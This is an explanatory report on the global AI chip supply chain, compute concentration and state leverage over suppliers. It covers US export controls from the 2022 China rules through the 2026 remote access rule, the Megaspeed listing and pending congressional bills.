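# AI agreements among rival powers and state leverage over compute suppliers

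## Computing power, its suppliers and the states that depend on them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs in large data centres on specialised processors that very few firms can supply. American companies design nearly all of the leading chips. One Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. A government with authority over one of these firms can order it to sell, withhold or attach conditions, and the order affects every customer further down the supply chain. The United States has used that power against China since October 2022, when it began requiring licences for sales of the most capable AI chips.

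The United States and China both have reasons to want common rules on AI. A serious accident, or an AI-assisted attack by a third party, could hurt both, and each would like assurance about what the other is building. These rivals, who might negotiate limits on AI, also sell or deny each other the hardware it needs. Control over supply gives a state leverage, the ability to change another state's decision by offering to provide something it needs or threatening to withhold it. A supplier could in principle offer chips in exchange for restraint in AI development. But denying chips can also persuade the other state that no deal is available and that it should make its own, after which the supplier has much less to offer.

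Americans disagree about how to use this position. In December 2024, after dozens of interviews, the Carnegie Endowment published an essay describing three camps. Advocates of control want to keep advanced AI within a small club of allies. Advocates of diffusion want to sell widely, so that American technology becomes established in foreign markets before China can offer an alternative. A middle group wants to use exports to bargain for political and technological concessions. Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who expect dramatic advances within a few years tend to think even a short lead is worth its commercial cost, while people who expect AI to spread over decades worry more about the markets that American firms would lose.

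### Units and terms

Compute means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, whether it comes as chips, data centres or rented cloud capacity. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that graphics processing units (GPUs) replaced ordinary processors for this work because the core of an AI model is multiplying grids and lists of numbers, and a GPU can do many multiplications at once. In 2017 Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market, added units to its GPUs solely for this arithmetic. Each unit multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, completing 64 multiply-and-add operations in every tick of the chip's clock.

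A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of that peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 29,000 H100s working for 100 days.

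An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before specified goods, software or technology may go to specified places, persons or uses. To decide which chips need a licence, US officials rely largely on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 at 16 bits, TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, notes that peak speed usually rises like this as bit length falls, so a manufacturer gains little by quoting its chip's speed at a different bit length. Epoch AI itself measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

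Both measures rest on paper specifications, which can mislead. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their attached memory took more than three years to double. A chip that has to wait for data runs below its peak speed. Specifications can also understate gains, as in a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule written in TPP therefore limits a close proxy for what governments care about.

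### From chip design to the cloud

The supply chain begins with design. Nvidia's chips made up 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google had 25.4 per cent, Amazon 4.6, AMD 4.1 and China's Huawei 3.2, so the four American designers together had more than 96 per cent. Some estimates of Nvidia's share are higher, including a New York Times estimate of about 90 per cent of the chips in big AI projects. Part of the difference probably arises because Google makes many chips for its own data centres, which a tally of open-market sales would miss. Software also protects Nvidia's position, because developers write their programs with its CUDA tools and moving that work to another maker's chips is slow and costly.

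Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists ASML of the Netherlands as the only supplier of EUV machines. This makes EUV lithography an extreme case of a chokepoint, a step that so few firms can perform that the state governing them can block everyone downstream. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the United States has had to bargain with it for cooperation.

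At the fabrication stage, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung followed with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. MacroPolo puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90 per cent. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals, so a buyer who switches from one American designer to another usually still depends on Taiwan.

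An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data. SK hynix of South Korea earned an estimated 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026; the shares sum to 101 because of rounding). Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). The change in ranking would matter little to a government considering leverage, because both firms are subject to the South Korean government's authority.

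Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one working part. The main process is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts it as one of the three critical components of an accelerator, along with advanced wafers and HBM. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch AI uses this to trace the chips through customs records.

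Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, then build the packaged chips into servers. Much of the assembly for the American market takes place in Mexico. According to a study described in Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, Mexico supplied roughly a quarter of AI-related imports into the United States in 2025. That category includes cooling systems and electrical equipment as well as computers.

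Cloud companies are at the end of the supply chain and rent out computing power by the hour or under long contracts. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a study of AI compute sovereignty, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford and Aalto universities examined nine leading public cloud providers and estimated that the nine together held about 70 per cent of the global market.

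The seven steps are a simplification. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to inputs such as helium. They compared this map with 117 policy documents from the European Union, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories in their study, and found that a third of the elements were never mentioned. Roughly a third of all references were to four items, which included public subsidies and rules on where data may be stored. Governments write about the finished product and tend to overlook the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind it, so a state may have leverage, or be vulnerable to it, at a point its own strategy does not mention.

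The United States is also exposed, because its chip designers cannot do without Taiwanese factories. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses trade tables to follow chips through each economy, puts China's vulnerability to a shock in semiconductor supply at 2.7 times the American level.

### Dependence on chips, data centres and models

A state without its own AI industry can depend on foreign suppliers in three ways, which differ mainly in how quickly the supplier can harm it.

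When a supplier stops selling AI chips to a country, the chips already there usually keep running for several years, but the country's share of the world's computing power gradually shrinks as others buy more. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same pace and few chips are retired, the share held by a country cut off today would fall to 40 per cent of its present level after one year and to 16 per cent after two.

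A state that depends on foreign-owned data centres can lose access to computing power much sooner, because the operator can close an account or refuse a customer without moving any hardware. The operator also answers to its home government. American and Chinese laws both require companies to comply with official demands for data, wherever it is stored.

A customer who reaches a model over the internet has the least protection. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and without a contractual remedy. The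 danger had been theoretical until then, but now no ally could assume that friendship with Washington guaranteed supply. The paper adds, however, that basic security failings still account for most successful cyber intrusions, so losing a frontier model harms national defence less today than it may later.

Building data centres at home does not end a state's dependence on foreign suppliers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide compute sovereignty into three measurable parts: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the nationality of the companies that supplied its chips. If an American cloud company builds a data centre in a small European state, fills it with Nvidia chips and uses it to serve an American model, the host state scores well on territory. But it still needs foreign consent for the next generation of chips, for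 continued use of the data centre's capacity, and for the model. Liu and Turobov find the same gap between location and ownership across the whole supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control.

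The host can bargain with its physical possession of the data centres. The Carnegie essay suggests that a government might seize data centres on its soil if it believed a major breakthrough was near, and compares this with Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. The comparison is limited because a canal keeps its value for decades, while a seized cluster gets no new chips and falls behind newer ones at the rate calculated above. Seizure therefore makes sense for a state that needs a large amount of compute soon and only once.

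Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have responded to the demand for independence by marketing "sovereign AI" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give customers more control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange dependence on the vendor rather than remove it. Few states could aim for more than partial independence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) observes that a state may be sovereign in some layers and dependent in others, and that adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it to countries behind the frontier. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which in practice means mapping dependencies layer by layer and spreading them over more suppliers. This is easier to do for cloud contracts than for EUV machines, which have only one supplier.

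### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production figures that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. The American lead is growing. 何 reports from the same data that the United States received 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger, at about 18 per cent, if one counts chips instead of computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

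Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski put the share of computing power controlled by the United States and China at about 90 per cent, while Epoch AI counts 82 per cent as located in the two countries. A count by control includes data centres that American firms own abroad, which a count by location leaves out.

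National totals also hide differences in what the hardware is suited for. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises an earlier census of public cloud GPUs that divided the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run models that others have trained, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A census of public clouds misses the hardware that companies keep for their own use. For example, Meta, one of the five largest owners, has no cloud division.

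The ownership data have several gaps that matter for policy, most of which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges. They record who owns a chip, but not who uses it or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute on which they train and run their models, so the database credits that capacity to the cloud companies that rent it to them. The data also leave out smuggled chips, a serious omission for China. Epoch AI estimates in separate work that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent remotely in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made the estimate in April 2026. Staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on large computing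 clusters, also treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque.

None of these gaps is likely to change the ranking. Even if Chinese holdings were twice the recorded level, the United States would still have several times as much. The gaps matter more for an agreement that capped each side's compute, because the uncertainty about China's stock is comparable in size to the stock itself.

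### Singapore

Singapore is rich, is friendly with the United States and has many data centres, but it depends on foreign suppliers for chips, AI models and much of its data-centre capacity.

In Singapore, the telecoms company Singtel and the government technology agency HTX both train AI on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*. So does the national research supercomputer, which has the country's largest cluster of advanced Nvidia GPUs and serves more than 9,000 public researchers. Singapore could in theory buy from AMD, but programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software would need reworking, and TSMC would still make the chips.

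Singaporean firms own some of the country's data centres, but many belong to foreign companies. Equinix, an American company, runs Nvidia chips there, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate cloud facilities. When Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers in Singapore lost access along with everyone else. More local hardware would not have helped, because the customers never had the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned).

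Singapore can reduce these dependencies one at a time. Its researchers could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, on the national supercomputer. Nobody could then withdraw the model or close their account. The chips would still be Nvidia's, and the leading developers of open-weight models are now Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge but warn that they are more politically exposed than most people assume.

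Another firm's conduct can also put the country's supply at risk. American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, helped get restricted chips into China. Experts told The Straits Times that data-centre operators across South-East Asia should expect stricter checks when they buy advanced American chips, even if they had nothing to do with the case.

### A ladder of agreements

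"An agreement on AI" can mean anything from a meeting to a treaty with inspectors. Claims about whether computing power helps bring one about are hard to judge without knowing which kind is meant. It is useful to rank agreements by how much the parties must give up.

Dialogue requires the least commitment. Officials or scientists meet, compare definitions and explain their concerns without promising anything. An incident channel requires slightly more, since the parties name contact points and agree to use them when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1963 when they set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. A political declaration states a shared principle or a promise of restraint without legal force, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

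A treaty is legally binding, but it may not give its parties a way to detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The strongest kind of agreement is therefore a treaty with verification, which lets each party check whether the others are complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side destroyed a whole class of missiles and let the other's inspectors onto its bases to confirm it.

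The role of computing power in an AI agreement depends on how ambitious the agreement is. Two rivals can open a hotline without knowing how many chips the other has, and a supplier gives up nothing by agreeing to talk. A verified ceiling on AI training would require each side to know, at least roughly, where the other's accelerators are and what they are being used for. Chips that nearly all pass through one company's packaging lines are easier to count than chips from a hundred factories, so the industry's concentration could help with verification, but only while buyers have no other suppliers.

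## How the United States controls suppliers of chips and computing power

The American government's power over chip suppliers comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorises the president to control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of this power through the Export Administration Regulations.

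Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on public consultation and court review of agency rules. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this exemption in November 2026 to restrict the rental of AI chips abroad without first inviting public comments. Exporters that dislike a rule can do little besides lobby, and chip companies lobby heavily.

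### How a licence requirement reaches a chip

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS's list of controlled items includes data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also on the list if its performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

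BIS also announces how it will review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, it rejects nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale. The government can therefore reopen a market, and close it again just as easily, by changing the review policy while keeping the licence requirement in place.

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under US law. The rule covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Practically every advanced chip factory relies on such equipment. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and according to the National Law Review (2026), a covered chip stays covered after a manufacturer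 builds it into a foreign-made server. The rule did not require Taiwan's consent. TSMC has strong reasons to comply because it needs American machines and software and sells most of its output to American customers.

The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence for anything subject to the regulations. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over possible chip smuggling, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Because the standard of proof is low, the government can list a suspected company quickly,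 but it can also harm one that has done nothing wrong.

BIS can extend US law to more foreign-made goods by adding a designation known as footnote 4 to a company's listing, which does not have this effect by itself. In October 2023 it applied footnote 4 to 13 Chinese entities that develop advanced chips, so foreign foundries needed an American licence to supply them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. BIS left footnote 4 off the Megaspeed listing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed buying Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, and that the listing subjects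 any application to a presumption of denial. That seems right for chips of the H100's class, but Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker chips made abroad.

Listed companies can also buy through affiliates. BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates in September 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

End-use controls apply to what the buyer will do with an item. The October 2022 rules, for example, required a licence for items going to supercomputers or chip factories in China. An exporter breaks such a rule if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Companies therefore have to investigate their customers, so they do much of the government's enforcement at their own expense.

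BIS can also require a licence for specified products by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect without a public rule, which makes it the fastest of these instruments. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering its A100 and H100 chips, several weeks before the general rule, and another in April 2025 covering the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China. Because of the second letter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic likewise imposed a licence requirement on one named firm.

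### From the first China rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 BIS put advanced chips on the control list for China and extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made ones, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but could do nearly the same arithmetic. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls, finds that BIS put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

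BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect in November 2023, revised the rules to use TPP and performance density instead of connection speed. It also required a licence for exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, a phrase lawyers were arguing about three years later. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 fell just below a secondary threshold of 2,400. Its fast memory still made it useful for running models. Nvidia had now twice built a product to fit the US limits, which were numerical and so allowed designers to work out exactly what they could sell.

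The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licence requirements for advanced chips to every country except 18 allies. Exporters could expect refusal for arms-embargoed countries, including China, and approval for most others up to a national cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an annual allowance for small orders of 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Trusted cloud companies could build abroad without a separate licence for each site if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

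The Diffusion Rule would have given Washington something to bargain over with more than a hundred governments if it had lasted. Many of those governments objected to it, as did the industry. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called it "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Microsoft's president told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 countries that they could not count on American AI. The European Commission complained that the rule made some member states second-class partners. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports.

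The older controls on China remained, but the promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took eighteen months, and BIS relied on warnings in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning to suppliers to be suspicious of data centres training models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A year later Commerce announced that it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026). Neither notice clearly prohibited Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy.

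### The H20 and H200 licences

The administration reversed its H20 ban within months. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China, and the government granted them export licences in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the policy by describing the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

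In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, this time for 25 per cent. The H200 performs arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has larger, faster memory. The following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualified only if it was already on sale in the United States. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists further conditions:

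- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to American users.
- The recipient must have physical security and customer checks that keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calculates that the volume limit could allow sales of as many as 2 million H200s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so full use of the allowance would have about doubled the country's stock. The commentary proposes replacing the limit with a target for the American lead in total computing power, perhaps eight or nine to one. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wanted sales to stop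 whenever the lead fell below ten to one.

Either version would be hard to apply because China's stock is uncertain, as is its domestic production. For 2025, the administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. A ratio is still the better target in principle because it measures what the policy is supposed to protect, while the existing cap compares sales of one chip model with other sales of the same model.

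The payments raise a separate legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge on exporters because it judged the charge to be a tax, not a fee for services. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees in connection with licence applications. Defenders of the H20 arrangement can answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China is not an export from an American state.

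The administration used a different method for the H200. It required the chips to be tested in the United States, so they had to enter the country before going to China, and in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on them. The government may tax imports, but a court might still ask whether this tariff was really the price of permission to export. Someone would first have to sue, and the companies paying the tariff had little reason to do so because they wanted the licences.

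The policy objection to the payments is harder to answer. A share of the revenue does not make a sale safer if it endangers national security, and if it does not, the basis for requiring a licence is weak. Charging for permission also suggests to other governments that the controls are negotiable. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence by November 2026, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

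### The remote access rule

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could rent access to chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but renting gave Chinese companies much the same computing power without smuggling.

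BIS acted against this trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

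The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 759 H100 chips, at 15,800 per chip, which is close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster this small, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a customer buy without a licence.

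There is a case for setting the threshold so low. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, which 759 chips could supply in about five months. But the threshold also covers capacity for running models, so it will apply to many customers who don't plan to train any.

BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. A customer's chips at different sites count together if the sites share work over a network. A restricted company also cannot avoid the limit by having a customer from an unrestricted country train or provide models for it. A supplier must find out how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

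The most important provision concerns chips that an operator already has. If the operator starts renting them to restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation even though no chip has moved. This extends a law about goods to a service that a foreign company provides outside the United States.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five, and has reserved the right to add other countries. Recipients in the five countries with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity, TPP and final destination. These reports could give Washington a partial register of American-owned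 chips abroad. A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates.

Suppose an operator in Singapore orders 2,000 H200s. The supplier needs a licence because of the destination. If the operator rents 800 of the chips, or 12.64 million TPP, to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, that needs a further authorisation. Renting out 700 chips, or 11.06 million TPP, would not need one unless the operator also rented the same customer another 100 at a linked site in Thailand, which would take the total over the limit. An American cloud company in Singapore could import its chips without the destination licence, but it would still need authorisation to rent 800 of them to the Chinese subsidiary. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and so encourages the foreign ownership of data centres that governments seeking compute sovereignty hope to reduce.

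Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat may still work because operators need new American chips to stay competitive.

An exception covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that the exception is unclear, because a passage in the rule's introduction gives operators of these systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

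BIS also tightened its control of foundries. They must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show it. A foundry now needs a licence to ship such a chip anywhere unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies, but it also affects Israel, an American partner with a substantial chip-design industry. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

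### Disputed authority

The weakest part of the remote access rule is its legal basis. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. It had held that position for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it.

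BIS can reply that it regulates the chips and what their owners do with them, not computing as such. That argument is stronger when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre whose customers it knows than when an operator bought its chips lawfully, never agreed to the new condition and has now signed a different customer.

In the rule's introduction, BIS also claimed that the phrase "for an entity" had always covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power, and it invited companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review commentary on the rule ridicules the idea that BIS had banned the practice in 2023 without anyone noticing. If BIS pursues old cases, companies will have reason to distrust its next assurance that something is legal. Otherwise, the claim may serve mainly to frighten operators into seeking licences.

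### Divided agencies

BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. BIS must still administer the rule, answer companies' questions about it and decide on the licences.

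The Megaspeed case shows how such a split can delay action. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to blacklist the company since autumn 2025, according to an Axios report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. People familiar with the discussions said Lutnick resisted for fear of worsening trade tensions with China. Commerce denied a report that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a confrontation over the matter, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

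In November 2026 Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured listing the company, but that Commerce "has the pen". The committee in charge of the Entity List can add a company by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule, so in practice it can hold up a listing that most other members want.

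Officials also disagree about what the president's policy is. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the A100, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Eleven months earlier, Trump had approved the H200, which has about three times the A100's total processing performance (TPP). A foreign government would have trouble knowing which official to believe when deciding whether to trust an American offer or fear an American threat.

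### Lobbying and Congress

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls than the administration wanted. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required manufacturers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and lawmakers dropped it from the annual defence bill. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

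Nvidia's position weakened sharply in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over a scandal connected to Megaspeed. Members of both parties took the opportunity to revive three bills. One, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment. The other two cover chips and would change the president's powers over them.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar chipmakers from selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The version introduced in the House would also make Commerce notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale, but the resolution would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.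 This check would therefore rarely stop a sale he wanted, and the flat ban would constrain him much more. The White House has added provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). They could give BIS some of the authority over rented computing that it now has to infer from older law.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's article in Townhall, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since undercut that objection by announcing that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its software, which can report processors' locations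 for government audits.

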